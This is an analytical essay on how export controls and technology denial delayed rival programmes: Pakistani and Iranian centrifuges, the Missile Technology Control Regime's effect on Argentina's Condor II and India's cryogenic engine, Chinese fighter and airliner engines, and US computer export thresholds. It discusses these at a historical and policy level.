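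Researchers disagree about whether the theft saved Pakistan any time. Kemp thinks it probably slowed the programme, because Khan's drawings were incomplete and showed an advanced machine that was hard to make, while Pakistan had been working on a simpler one. Montgomery adds that Urenco had already abandoned the stolen design, and that the drawings came without its engineers' tacit knowledge of why they had made their choices. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) argues instead that Khan's network greatly advanced the programme by obtaining technology and goods for a country with almost no industrial capability.

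Kemp compares Pakistan's six years with the two-year average for independent programmes, but that average comes largely from countries like Britain and Sweden. Pakistan might have taken four years, or ten, to build a simple machine. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that having the blueprints of a difficult machine did not let Pakistan build it quickly.

### Iran: decades of dependence

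Iran began its centrifuge programme in the mid-1980s. Its first blueprints and components came from abroad, as Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008) recounts. Khan's organisation was the main supplier, so Iran inherited Pakistan's difficult design, along with incomplete plans and used or broken parts. The programme had run in secret for more than 15 years when Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building two plants.

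In April 2006, about 21 years after its programme started, Iran announced that it had enriched uranium in a small cascade. Steady production is harder to date, but it began between 23 and 29 years after the start. Iran was installing machines in its underground plant at Natanz by 2008, and by 2014 it had about 19,000, with roughly 9,000 running. This range counts uranium enriched to any level, while the Pakistani date is for bomb material. Iran's engineers recognised that the design they had bought was poor, but they did not test their first machine of a new design until 2009.

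| Rival | Work or theft | First success | Steady production | Years from work or theft | Years from 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1975 | about 1981 | about 1983 | 6 and 8 | 21 and 23 |
| Iran | about 1985 | 2006 | 2008–2014 | 21 and 23–29 | 46 and 48–54 |

### How much of the delay came from controls

Kemp concludes that technology stopped being a real barrier to centrifuges during the 1970s and 1980s, and that governments should address states' reasons for wanting a bomb. The obvious objection is that Iran needed two decades to develop a centrifuge. If a handful of engineers can do it in two years, something must have slowed Iran down, and export controls are a natural candidate.

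Kemp partly agrees, accepting that controls force a state to develop the machine and solve its problems alone, restrict high-performance centrifuges, and can worsen a weak programme's internal troubles, as in Libya and possibly Iraq. The presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* goes further, arguing that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and therefore concentrated on buying abroad. Foreign suppliers are a chokepoint for states in that position.

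Dependence also exposed these programmes, because Khan's customers used the same parts and intelligence agencies that had penetrated his network could follow them to each buyer. In 2003 the agencies tracked a cargo from the factory to a German-owned ship bound for Libya and intercepted it. Libya then gave up its programme. Knowledge of the shared design later helped the saboteurs who attacked Iran's plants with the Stuxnet computer virus. By contrast, American intelligence did not learn of the Soviet Union's centrifuge plants until 34 years after the first large one opened. Controls on general-purpose goods work only when the seller's government knows that the buyer has a weapons programme, so they are least effective against a state that buys little and keeps its programme secret.

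Poor management is a rival explanation for the slow programmes. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 17 serious attempts to build a nuclear weapon. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three had succeeded by 2013, taking about 17 years, and Iran's was unfinished. If technical difficulty decided the outcome, the later projects should have been faster, because most of the science was public by then.

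Hymans blames the failures on rulers who interfere in technical decisions and promote loyal staff over competent ones, which is easier where state institutions are weak. Iraq spent about a billion dollars during the 1980s and produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium. The countries that failed had a higher average income at the start than those that succeeded, so lack of money does not explain the failures. China, which was poor and in turmoil, built a bomb in nine years under a general who protected the scientists and let them make the technical decisions.

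Hymans also argues against giving the controls most of the credit, because inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, but projects had been slowing down since the 1970s. The argument is persuasive for Iraq, which bought a great deal in the 1980s and still failed. It is weaker for Iran, where most of the delay came after the rules tightened and the country's supplier came under surveillance.

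The two explanations are hard to separate because the same states tend to have both problems. A badly run programme struggles to make its own parts and has to buy them, so every refusal or faulty shipment delays it, while an embargo has little effect on a programme that can make the parts itself. Montgomery observes that states seeking assistance are often the least able to use it, so the slow progress of Khan's customers doesn't show that his help slowed them. Controls probably added years in Iran and Libya, but Iran took 21 years to reach its first success, and nobody can say how much sooner a competent programme would have got there under the same controls.

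### Few states wanted the bomb

The spread of centrifuges has barely changed the number of nuclear-armed states. Montgomery attributes this partly to the difficulty of absorbing foreign technology and partly to a lack of demand. Japan, Sweden, Australia and West Germany explored nuclear weapons without going further, and Brazil and Argentina made only limited attempts, apparently because none of them had a clear enough reason to continue. Kemp observes that most countries with centrifuges seem satisfied with being able to build a bomb if they need one. Many also have economic and security ties with the United States that a weapons programme would endanger.

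Sweden developed the centrifuge despite the secrecy agreement of 1960 and then stopped, so its lack of a bomb is not evidence that the agreement worked. Secrecy failed early, but the wave of new nuclear powers that American officials feared did not follow. Pakistan is still the only country to have built its first bomb with uranium from centrifuges. North Korea had Khan's help and now makes its own centrifuges, but it used plutonium in its first test in 2006.

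## Missiles and rocket engines: an agreement among suppliers

A state with a bomb also needs a way to deliver it. In the late 1970s American officials began to worry about ballistic missiles, which arrive faster than aircraft and with less warning. The programmes that concerned them most were in Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India. All five depended on parts and know-how from a few industrial countries (Bowen 1997, *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*). No single supplier could stop these programmes, so the suppliers had to restrict exports together. On 16 April 1987, after four years of talks, the G7 countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime.

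### How the regime works

The founders chose the regime's threshold, 500 kilograms carried for 300 kilometres, with nuclear weapons in mind. According to Bowen, 500 kilograms was roughly the minimum weight of a crude nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres was a strategic distance in a compact region such as the Middle East. The Soviet Scud-B missile, with a range of 280 kilometres, fell just below the range threshold. Karp says in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* that this was deliberate, because about a dozen countries already had Scuds and the negotiators had given up on stopping them.

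The regime sorts goods into two categories. Category I contains complete rockets above the threshold, the factories that make them, and major parts such as stages, engines and guidance sets. Members are supposed to refuse almost all exports of these goods and never to sell the factories. Category II consists mostly of goods that also have civilian uses, such as propellants, structural materials and flight instruments. Governments have more freedom to approve these exports.

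Space rockets fall under the same rules as missiles because the technology is nearly identical. The United States needed about 18 months to persuade the other G7 countries to accept this. The MTCR guidelines exempt national space programmes only if they could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. Few large rockets meet that condition.

Each member makes its own licensing decisions, applying the rules at its "sovereign national discretion", according to the MTCR (2017) handbook. At first this let a good deal through. When members compared their control lists, they found differences in the goods they restricted. A Pentagon official complained in 1989 of trying for two years to get the US Commerce Department to control mixers for rocket propellant. In November 1990 Congress passed a law requiring sanctions on American and foreign companies and other bodies that took part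 in trade the regime prohibited.

Because the regime restricts only what its members sell, its effect depends on where a missile programme buys its parts. A programme that needs German guidance systems and Italian motors will struggle if both governments refuse to sell them. If the supplier is not a member, the members can only threaten it or offer it something better. They could offer Russia a great deal in 1993, but very little that would persuade North Korea, which was already isolated and under embargo.

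### Argentina gives up the Condor II

Argentina's air force began work on a small missile, the Condor I, in 1979. After Argentina lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, the air force wanted a missile that could reach the islands from the mainland. The Condor II was meant to carry 500 kilograms about 1,000 kilometres. According to NTI, an American organisation that tracks weapons programmes, Iraq agreed to pay just over three-quarters of the cost, more than $3 billion, while Egypt acted as a middleman. Both countries wanted a missile that could hit Israel. More than 150 West European engineers and 20 companies took part, and the guidance, motors and mobile launchers came from firms in West Germany, Italy and France.

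The governments of those three countries joined the regime in 1987, but some of their companies kept helping for a time. Companies in Sweden and Switzerland, which were not yet members, also helped. By 1990 Argentina had a factory and five prototypes, but the guidance system still didn't work and the missile had never flown.

By then the partnership had collapsed. In 1988 American prosecutors charged an Egyptian-born scientist, Abdelkader Helmy, with conspiring to export missile materials, and the case exposed the purchasing network. Egypt withdrew in 1989, and Iraq stopped paying the same year, its finances strained by the war with Iran and a fall in oil prices. That September the US government warned Argentina's new president, Carlos Menem, that the country would lose American credits and funding if it continued the project. Argentina had inflation of 40 percent a month and was behind on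 its $60 billion foreign debt. Dinshaw Mistry, a political scientist whom NTI cites, estimated that finishing the missile without the partners would have cost at least another $6.6 billion.

Menem had ended the programme by November 1990, according to a CIA report described by the Federation of American Scientists. In 1993 Argentina joined the regime, and the United States authorised the sale of advanced computers, nuclear technology and aircraft guidance systems to the country.

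Bowen attributes the cancellation largely to the embargo and American diplomacy, but Argentina probably could not have afforded the missile even if every supplier had stayed. The embargo contributed most clearly by making the missing guidance system harder to buy, which raised the cost of finishing the missile just as the money ran out.

### India builds the engine it could not buy

India lost its supplier three years later and carried on. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted a cryogenic upper stage, which burns very cold propellants (in this case liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen), so that its new rocket, the GSLV, could launch two-tonne communications satellites. In the mid-1970s a French company had offered the technology for 10 million rupees, but ISRO turned it down because its engineers were busy with another engine. When ISRO asked again in the late 1980s, the French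 price was a thousand times higher. Japan refused, and talks with the United States failed. According to Frontline, an Indian news magazine, ISRO estimated that it would need about 15 years to develop the engine on its own and six years with imported technology.

In January 1991 the Soviet agency Glavkosmos agreed to supply two finished stages and the technology to make more in India. The engine was far above the regime's Category I threshold, a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burn time) of 1,100 kilonewton-seconds. The version that India later built produces 73.55 kilonewtons for 720 seconds, according to ISRO's *Indigenous Cryogenic Engine and Stage*. That is about 53,000 kilonewton-seconds, or 48 times the threshold. S. Chandrashekhar, an ISRO official, warned that American sanctions were inevitable and that the failing Soviet Union would give in to pressure. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet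 cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody at ISRO would listen.

The United States imposed two-year sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos in May 1992. It also offered Russia, which had inherited the contract, a part in the International Space Station and access to the commercial launch market. India Environment Portal's *Russia`s selfish volte face* (1993) recounts that Yuri Koptev, who led the Russian side in the talks, told a parliamentary hearing in Moscow that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million, compared with $350 million from India. In July 1993 Russia told India that it could not transfer the technology or the production equipment.

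Russia could still sell finished stages, and it eventually supplied seven. Washington tolerated this because it worried more about the military uses of the know-how than about the engines themselves, according to a report by the US Congress's technology office cited by Frontline. The Defense Science Board had drawn the same distinction in 1976.

Sources disagree about how much know-how had already reached India. Indian space scientists claimed that colleagues had obtained drawings of the engine from Russian experts, according to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*. The Space Review maintains that ISRO started from scratch. ISRO modelled its engine closely on the Russian one, so it probably had at least some of the design.

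If it did have the drawings, they saved less time than officials expected. In July 1993 ISRO's chairman, U. R. Rao, told The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, that a rocket with an Indian cryogenic engine would be ready in about four years. ISRO's engineers were privately saying ten years, and the first successful flight came after 20.

Much of the difficulty was in manufacturing. Hydrogen is liquid only below minus 253 degrees Celsius, while the chamber where it burns is hotter than 3,000. The Russian design first burns hydrogen with a little oxygen, uses the hot gas to drive a pump, and burns the gas again with the rest of the oxygen. This makes the engine more efficient but more complicated. The pump turns about 40,000 times a minute and moves up to 18 kilograms of propellant a second, with gas at over 500 degrees at one end and liquid hydrogen at the other. To make the combustion chamber, Indian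 engineers had to learn vacuum brazing, a way of joining metal parts in a furnace without air, which alone took them considerable time.

ISRO started the project in April 1994. Its first engine test, in February 2000, stopped after 15 seconds because a punctured helium tube had cut off the hydrogen supply, according to Frontline's *The cryogenic quest*. In March 2002 an engine ran on the ground for 12 minutes, the length of a real flight (SpaceNews, 2002). The engine failed to ignite on its first flight, in April 2010, and first flew successfully on 5 January 2014. If the 2002 test is counted as the end of the denial, the denial ended almost 12 years before India could put a satellite into orbit with its own engine.

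Meanwhile, India launched its GSLV rockets with the Russian stages, flying the first in April 2001 and using six of the seven stages by the end of 2010. The stages were a poor substitute at first. Their engine had never flown and they were heavier than promised, so the first rocket carried a satellite of 1.5 tonnes instead of the planned 2.5. Sources disagree on how many of the six flights succeeded. Frontline counts two, while Deccan Herald's *GSLV chronology* (2014) lists four.

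ISRO's forecasts allow a rough estimate of the added delay. The agency expected to need 15 years alone and six with help, a difference of nine years. Working alone took 20 years, a third longer than forecast. If a project with Russian help had overrun by the same proportion, it would have taken eight years, and the added delay would be 12 years. Both figures depend on how realistic the six-year estimate was, and ISRO had used it to justify importing the technology. The stages that Russia did sell also made an Indian engine less urgent, which may explain some of the delay.

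The delay mainly affected India's satellite launches. No country uses cryogenic engines in ballistic missiles, and the official reason for the restriction was that experience in assembling rocket stages could help a missile programme. India developed its Agni missiles anyway, and by 2012 it was working on one with a range of about 5,000 kilometres.

### North Korea sells to others

North Korea bought a few Soviet-made Scud-B missiles from Egypt in the late 1970s, copied them and developed larger ones. Braun and Chyba (2004), in *Proliferation Rings*, describe it as the hub of a network that supplied Pakistan, Iran, Egypt, Iraq, Libya, Syria and Yemen. These sales broke no agreement, because neither North Korea nor its customers belonged to the regime. Pakistan turned to North Korea in the early 1990s, when the United States was pressing China to stop selling it missiles. Plans to supply Pakistan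 with the Nodong, which can fly at least 1,000 kilometres, date from as early as 1993, and Pakistan tested its own version in April 1998. North Korea also provided engines for Iran's Shahab-3 and solved manufacturing problems there. Braun and Chyba conclude that such help shortened development times, though nobody knows how long either country would have needed alone. Karp reports evidence that North Korea's missiles relied on Russian parts and technology, even though Russia had joined the regime in 1995.

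### How much credit the regime deserves

Most assessments credit the regime with slowing the spread of missiles. Bowen thinks it slowed the spread dramatically by raising the economic and political burden of developing them. Karp counts roughly a dozen countries that were considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s and only four in 2012: Iran, North Korea, India and possibly Pakistan. Mistry (2003) is more sceptical, arguing in *Beyond the MTCR* that the regime may temporarily weaken a state's determination to build missiles but cannot ultimately prevent it from building them.

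Mistry's view fits the countries that persisted, including India, Iran and North Korea. It fits Argentina less well, which still has no ballistic missile production more than thirty years after giving up the Condor. But Argentina also had a debt crisis, a civilian government that wanted American goodwill, and improving relations with its old rival Brazil. Any of these might have ended the programme without an embargo. Karp accepts that the end of the Cold War and the decline of wars between states played major roles. It is also unclear how much export controls contributed to the fall in North Korea's missile exports, which one analyst Karp cites attributes more to a shortage of buyers.

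Karp also points out that technical difficulty was not why countries gave up long-range missiles. Several went on to build space rockets. Many got something in return for giving up the missiles. Brazil joined the regime in 1995 after winning access to American help with its space programme, and South Korea joined in 2001 after winning permission for smaller missiles and larger space rockets. The United States also persuaded Taiwan and South Korea to suspend space-rocket projects by arguing that they would never earn back their costs. In these cases, refusing to supply parts was only one element of a bargain, and it worked best on governments that already had other reasons to stop.

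A 1995 American intelligence estimate relied on the regime when it predicted that no country beyond the established nuclear powers would acquire, within 15 years, a missile able to reach the mainland United States. A review panel led by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, objected that the estimate put too much weight on a voluntary agreement. The forecast still held. By 2012 North Korea had tried rockets with intercontinental potential, but without success. The regime may not have been the reason, since North Korea was also poor and isolated.

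### Delay and abandonment

Abandonment has to be recorded as a separate outcome, along with the government's other reasons for giving up. An abandoned programme has no hold time, and it cannot be counted as an unfinished case because the rival is no longer trying. Treating the Condor II as a hold of nearly 40 years that is still running would exaggerate how hard the missile was to build, but leaving it out would hide what may have been the regime's most useful effect.

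India's hold time starts in July 1993, when its last willing supplier withdrew, and the others start in 1987, when the regime began. The Indian engine has been in steady production since the mid-2010s, when it had flown successfully three times and replaced the Russian one. India has not matched Russia in rocket engines more broadly. *Russia may possibly fuel ISRO's semi‑cryogenic rocket engines* (The Week, 2026) reports that in March 2026 India's large kerosene and liquid oxygen engine was still not ready, and India was looking to Russia for engines again.

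| Programme | Outcome | Year | Years from start of denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, cryogenic engine | First success, in flight | 2014 | 20 |
| India, cryogenic engine | Steady production | mid-2010s | over 20 |
| India, rocket engines generally | Parity not reached | 2026 | at least 32 |
| Pakistan, Nodong type | First success, with North Korean help | 1998 | 11 |
| Iran, Shahab-3 | First success, with North Korean help | by 2003 | at most 16 |
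| Argentina, Condor II | Abandoned | 1990 | none |
| Brazil, long-range missiles | Abandoned | by 1995 | none |
| Libya, long-range missiles | Abandoned | 2003 | none |

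## Jet engines: manufacturing skill that is hard to copy

India's cryogenic engine has to run for 12 minutes, while a fighter's jet engine has to run for hundreds or thousands of hours. Yet the first jet engines were fairly easy to copy. In 1946 the British government let Rolls-Royce sell the Soviet Union its Nene, then one of the most powerful jet engines in the world. Soviet engineers took the engines apart, measured the parts and analysed the metal, and by 1948 they were producing a copy, the RD-45. The RD-45 and an improved version powered thousands of MiG-15 fighters, which fought American jets over Korea from 1950. Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues point out in *Powering Proliferation* that the Soviet engineers were not beginners, since their country had also captured German jet technology at the end of the war.

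Britain sold the Nene engine freely, so there is no hold time to measure. The case does show how much a rival could once learn from an engine alone. The Nene had one compressor wheel and one ring of solid metal turbine blades. The hardest part to reproduce was the blades' heat-resistant alloy, and Soviet metallurgists had samples of it.

### Why a turbofan is harder to copy

Modern fighters and airliners use turbofans, in which a fan at the front pushes some of the air around the engine's hot core. Inside the core, a compressor squeezes the rest of the air, fuel burns in it, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives the fan and the compressor. Hotter gas yields more power from an engine of the same size, so designers have kept raising the temperature. *Why China is racing to develop its own commercial jet engine* (Kok, 2026) quotes aviation analyst Mayur Patel as saying that turbine blades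 must withstand 1,600 degrees Celsius and forces of 10 to 30 tonnes for thousands of hours. The blades' nickel alloys melt at lower temperatures, roughly 1,300 to 1,400 degrees.

The blades survive because the metal stays cooler than the gas around it. Air from the compressor flows through narrow channels inside each blade and leaves through tiny holes, spreading a cool film over the surface. A ceramic coating adds more protection. To form the channels, a foundry casts the blade around a ceramic core and then dissolves the core.

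The metal also has to resist stretching. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and under heat and load it tends to deform and crack along the boundaries between them. Foundries avoid this by growing each blade as a single crystal. They draw the mould slowly out of a furnace so that the metal hardens from one end, and a narrow passage lets only one crystal grow into the blade. If the mould cools unevenly, other crystals form and the foundry has to scrap the blade.

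A rival with a captured engine can measure a blade, X-ray its channels and analyse its alloy. These tests don't show how fast to draw the mould from the furnace, or how to keep the core from shifting or breaking. Stolen drawings give the intended dimensions but often not the reasons for them, and a variation of a tenth of a millimetre can matter in a turbofan. Many faults appear only after long use, so engineers have to run engines until something breaks, change the design or the process, and run them again.

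Espionage has therefore helped China less than one might expect. Holderness and colleagues describe the cases of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who targeted experts at Western aerospace companies, and Xiaoqing Zheng, whom an American court convicted in connection with the theft of turbine-seal secrets. They conclude that China had not managed to use the stolen information to make its engine industry self-sufficient. David Markov of the Institute for Defense Analyses, whom they quote, attributes this to a lack of apprenticeships and of decades of specialised experience. However, successful uses of stolen information are less likely to become public.

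Chinese engine makers also depend on foreign production tools. They could make every engine part in China, but they used Western machines to do it. They still imported the most complex machines, which move a cutting tool or workpiece along five or seven axes, from German, Japanese and Italian firms. A complete ban on such tools might have slowed the Chinese programmes more than the ban on engines did, but nobody tried one.

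### From the Spey licence to the WS-10

In 1976 Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to make the Spey, a turbofan for attack aircraft. The Defense Science Board warned against this kind of factory deal the same year. According to Holderness and colleagues, the Chinese version, the WS-9, was supposed to enter production in about 10 years, but the production line did not produce homegrown engines until 2013, 37 years after the sale, even though Rolls-Royce had agreed to teach China to make the engine.

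China began developing its own fighter engine, the WS-10, in 1986. Western governments banned arms sales to China in 1989, after the Tiananmen Square massacre. Britain went on exporting Spey engine parts for a time, but 1989 is the clearest start of Western denial. Russia soon replaced the West as a supplier. It sold China Su-27 fighters and a licence to build them, and Chinese engineers used what they learned from the aircraft in the WS-10. China also bought complete Russian engines of the AL-31F family, and its purchases rose from four in 2001 to 45 a year by 2011.

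Chopra, a retired Indian air marshal, writes in *Why China Pulled Ahead of India in Fighter Jet Engine Race* that the WS-10 received its design and production certification in 2005, but some early engines failed after a few dozen hours of flight. Turbine blades overheated and cracked, and engines stalled in the air. The Chinese armed forces recorded nearly 20,000 faults in the first three years of use. The early blades had crystals aligned along their length rather than the more advanced single-crystal structure, and could not withstand the heat and pressure in the core.

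It is harder to say when the WS-10 became dependable. Chopra dates reliable mass production to the early 2010s, but also says the engine was still too unreliable for front-line use in 2017. *Buy, Build, or Steal* (Saunders and Wiseman, 2011) reports that China's two most modern fighters in production, the J-10 and J-11B, still used Russian engines in December 2011. The best date for steady production is 2019, when China began fitting an improved version, the WS-10B, to the J-10C, a single-engine fighter that is usually lost if its engine fails.

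Even then the WS-10 did not match its foreign competitors. Chopra says it still runs for less time between failures than the Russian AL-31F. Holderness and colleagues say Chinese engines have at most a quarter of the service life of Western ones. An air force with enough money can cope with this by buying more engines and overhauling them more often.

India shows how much the outcome depended on the rival. It began developing a fighter engine, the Kaveri, the same year China began its own, and faced technology sanctions after its 1998 nuclear tests. India designed the Kaveri for its Tejas fighter, but the engine never powered the Tejas, which flies with American engines. India is now preparing a simpler version for drones. Chopra estimates that China has spent $42 billion on aircraft engines since 1986, while India has spent about $239 million on the Kaveri. The Chinese figure covers many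 engines and the Indian figure only one, but that alone cannot explain so large a gap.

Organisation also mattered. China used to tie engine research to particular aircraft, so when it cancelled an aircraft, the engine work stopped too. In 2016 it merged its scattered engine makers into one state company, the Aero Engine Corporation of China, and made engines a national priority. Narayanan (2024), in *China thrusts forward on military aero-engine development*, credits these reforms with much of the recent progress.

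### The position in December 2026

Most new Chinese fighters now have Chinese engines. The J-20, China's first stealth fighter, entered service in 2017 with Russian engines. China showed two J-20s with its own engines at the Zhuhai airshow in September 2021, according to *China preps rollout of a new carrier-based fighter jet* (Yeo, 2021). A later version of the Chinese WS-10 became the standard engine for new aircraft. The J-10C and J-16 also use the WS-10, according to *編號「040081」殲-15T現身珠海 陸自產「海太行」發動機曝光* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒.

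The J-15T, a carrier fighter, switched from Russian to Chinese engines later. It is on display at Zhuhai this month with WS-10 engines adapted to salt air and catapult launches. After Russia refused to sell it finished carrier fighters, China developed the original J-15 by studying a prototype bought from Ukraine, as Lenta.ru's *Стремление Китая отказаться от российских АЛ-31Ф оценили* (2026) recounts. The prototype helped China build the airframe, but the early J-15s still needed Russian engines.

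China has been replacing Russian engines gradually. For new fighters, the change ran from about 2019 to the mid-2020s. For the air force as a whole, it was unfinished in July 2024, when Narayanan wrote that China still relied heavily on Russian engines for fighters, bombers and large transport aircraft. Aircraft that China built with Russian engines will also need spare parts for years.

The WS-15, a more powerful engine for the J-20, is less far along. China started work on it in the late 1990s, and it first flew on a J-20 in 2022 or 2023. Its designers want up to 40,000 pounds of thrust, compared with 32,000 to 35,000 for the strongest versions of the WS-10. Chopra wrote in July 2026 that the WS-15 was in serial production and powering J-20s. But the first two upgraded J-20As to appear at Zhuhai this December, both from an operational brigade, still had WS-10 engines. Newdick (2026), in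 *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, considers it unclear how many WS-15s are in service. The engine may have problems, or the air force may find the latest WS-10 good enough.

The table counts Western denial from 1989 and uses the WS-10's certification as the latest possible date for its first success.

| Engine | Finish line | Year | Years from 1989 | Years from start of programme |
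|---|---|---|---|---|
| WS-10 | First success | by 2005 | at most 16 | at most 19 |
| WS-10 | Steady production | 2019 | 30 | 33 |
| WS-15 | First success, in flight | 2022 or 2023 | 33 or 34 | about 25 |
| WS-15 | Steady production | unconfirmed in December 2026 | not known | not known |
| Chinese fighter engines generally | Parity with the West | not reached by December 2026 | at least 37 | not applicable |

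### An airliner engine without an embargo

Airliner engines help to separate the effect of technical difficulty from the effect of export denial, because Western companies have sold them to China almost without interruption. The C919, China's first large modern airliner, has carried passengers since 2023 using LEAP-1C engines, made by a joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran. The United States suspended sales of these engines in May 2025, during a trade dispute, and allowed them again in July.

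China still has no airliner engine of its own in commercial service. The Aero Engine Corporation is developing one, the CJ-1000A, for the C919. By the end of November 2026 the engine had completed most of its certification tests, which cover high altitude, ice, water ingestion and bird strikes, and China's aviation regulator was reviewing it. The Chinese journalist 于 (2026) writes in *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* that approval may come in 2027 or 2028. The C919 will then need further flight tests and approval with the new engine, because changing an airliner's engines counts as a major redesign. Patel expects mass production around 2030.

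Some of the delay may reflect a lack of urgency. Kok dates the start of China's race to build its own airliner engine to 2016. Airlines that can buy a proven engine have little reason to want an untested one. The brief ban of 2025 strengthened the case for a Chinese engine. Comac, which makes the C919, had planned to deliver up to 75 C919s that year but delivered 13, partly because engines and other parts arrived unsteadily.

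GE and Safran also sold China engines without teaching it to make the hottest parts, and they would have kept those methods from any competitor. The CJ-1000A is therefore evidence that a country can import a product for decades without learning to make it, but we can't tell from it how fast China would have progressed if foreign engine makers had been willing to teach it.

The Spey is better evidence of how much denial delayed the WS-10. China took 37 years to produce the Spey under licence and 33 to bring the WS-10 into steady production. A cautious reading is that most of the WS-10's 30-year hold time came from the difficulty of the work, and that denial added a smaller, unknown part. Taken literally, the two figures suggest that denial added nothing, but China was much poorer in 1976 than in the 2000s, and it may have put less effort into an ageing British design than into its main fighter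 engine.

### Has complexity made copying slower?

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) offers a general argument that fits the contrast between the Nene and the WS-10. It argues that a country behind in technology can no longer catch up cheaply by copying the leader, as it could around 1900, because weapons have become much more complex. Many scholars assume that such a country still can. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million.

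In their view, complexity hinders copying in two ways. A rival now needs specialised laboratories, factories and staff before it can use a foreign design, and a strong civilian industry no longer supplies them. During the First World War, car makers could switch to making aircraft engines. Japan later had an advanced industry and American help, but still spent at least twice the price of an F-16 on a fighter that was no better. Complexity also spreads the necessary knowledge across a large organisation. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a spy or defector could pass on only a fraction of the engineers' knowledge.

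Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. When the United States needed more of a material code-named Fogbank for its nuclear warheads, few records remained from the 1980s and almost all the experienced staff had left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million.

The Gillis compare two attempts to catch up. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, which made existing battleships obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design, and its leaders had held back research on turbines. Germany still matched the new type within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, its gunnery was nearly as accurate as Britain's, with 2.3 percent of German shells and 2.45 percent of British shells hitting their targets.

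China had more advantages when it set out to match the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Its economy grew by 3,092 percent between 1991 and 2017, compared with 88 percent for Germany between 1890 and 1916. Its military spending rose almost tenfold, to $228 billion. It also had foreign partners, imported aircraft to study and a large cyber-espionage effort. Yet the Gillis judged that, 20 years after the programme began, China's stealth fighter was still inferior to the F-22.

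Two cases cannot isolate the effect of complexity, and Germany and China also started from different positions. Germany was new to modern battleships but already had the industries needed to build them. Krupp's 6-inch armour was about as effective as 8-inch British armour, and German chemists made better propellants. China started its stealth programme when it could design only old Soviet types of aircraft. Some of the difference between five years and more than 20 must come from how far behind each country was at the start.

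The Gillis argued mainly against the view that military technology spreads easily. They quoted the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who had written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and that growing ties with commercial industry could make military technology more "lootable". Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in the same journal, which printed the exchange with the Gillis as *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019).

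The evidence is mixed on how well aircraft technology carries over between commercial and military use. Saunders and Wiseman found that China had applied technology from commercial aviation to military aircraft since 2004. But engine skills seem to carry over less well. Li Hanming, an aviation expert quoted by Kok, says the maker of the CJ-1000A still has a lot to learn about commercial engines despite its military experience, because airlines want safety, low fuel consumption and little maintenance.

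The Gillis also replied to another critic, Robert Farley, in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019). They argued that weapons leave almost no room for error, so even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure would be unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. China began fitting the WS-10B to its single-engine J-10C the same year. Either the engine had become reliable enough or the Chinese air force accepted more risk than the Gillis thought possible.

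China's progress since 2019 supports the claim that copying has become slow, at least for engines. The F-22 has been able to cruise at supersonic speed without burning extra fuel in its exhaust since 2005. Newdick says the WS-15 engine is meant to give China's J-20 the same ability, but 21 years after the F-22 had it, it is not clear that the engine is in regular service. A commentator quoted by Li (2026) in *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A, J-20S* says that China's engines already let the J-20 sustain supersonic speeds, but the source is state television.

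Their forecast that China would not erode American military superiority any time soon looks weaker. Saunders and Wiseman had expected engine and other problems to keep the J-20 out of service until about 2020, but China put it into service three years earlier with Russian engines. China then replaced those with an engine less powerful than the one it wanted, and the J-20 fleet has kept growing.

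## Computers: denying finished machines while the frontier moves

The engineers who designed the F-22 used a Cray supercomputer that could in theory perform 958 million operations a second. By about 2001, mass-produced Pentium processors offered roughly four times that speed, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). The F-22's engine is still hard to match, but an ordinary office soon had more computing power than the aircraft's designers had used. A government that restricts computers therefore has to keep deciding which ones are still worth restricting.

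### How a performance threshold works

From the early 1990s the US Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and exporters needed a licence to sell a machine rated above a threshold. The threshold was 195 MTOPS in 1992. By 2002 it was 190,000 for sales to China, Russia and India, almost ten doublings in ten years. American controls on AI chips since 2022 also use performance thresholds.

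The figures for 2000 show why officials kept raising it. That August the Clinton administration set the threshold for these countries at 28,000 MTOPS. The fastest mass-market processor then scored between 3,000 and 4,000, according to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. Suppose that an ordinary computer scored 3,500 and that this figure doubled every two years. The time until it reaches the threshold is

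T = d × log₂(L / P)

where d is the doubling time, L the threshold and P the present score. Here L / P is 8, or three doublings, so an ordinary desktop would need an export licence after six years. Bigger machines get there much sooner. Manufacturers expected a computer with eight processors and a rating of 26,000 to be widely available in early 2001. At the same pace of improvement, its successors would pass 28,000 within three months. The administration raised the threshold to 85,000 in January 2001, five months after setting it.

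The two-year doubling is slightly too fast for those years, but the result is realistic. Most new desktops in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000, so many exceeded the 1996 limit of 7,000 for civilian buyers in China.

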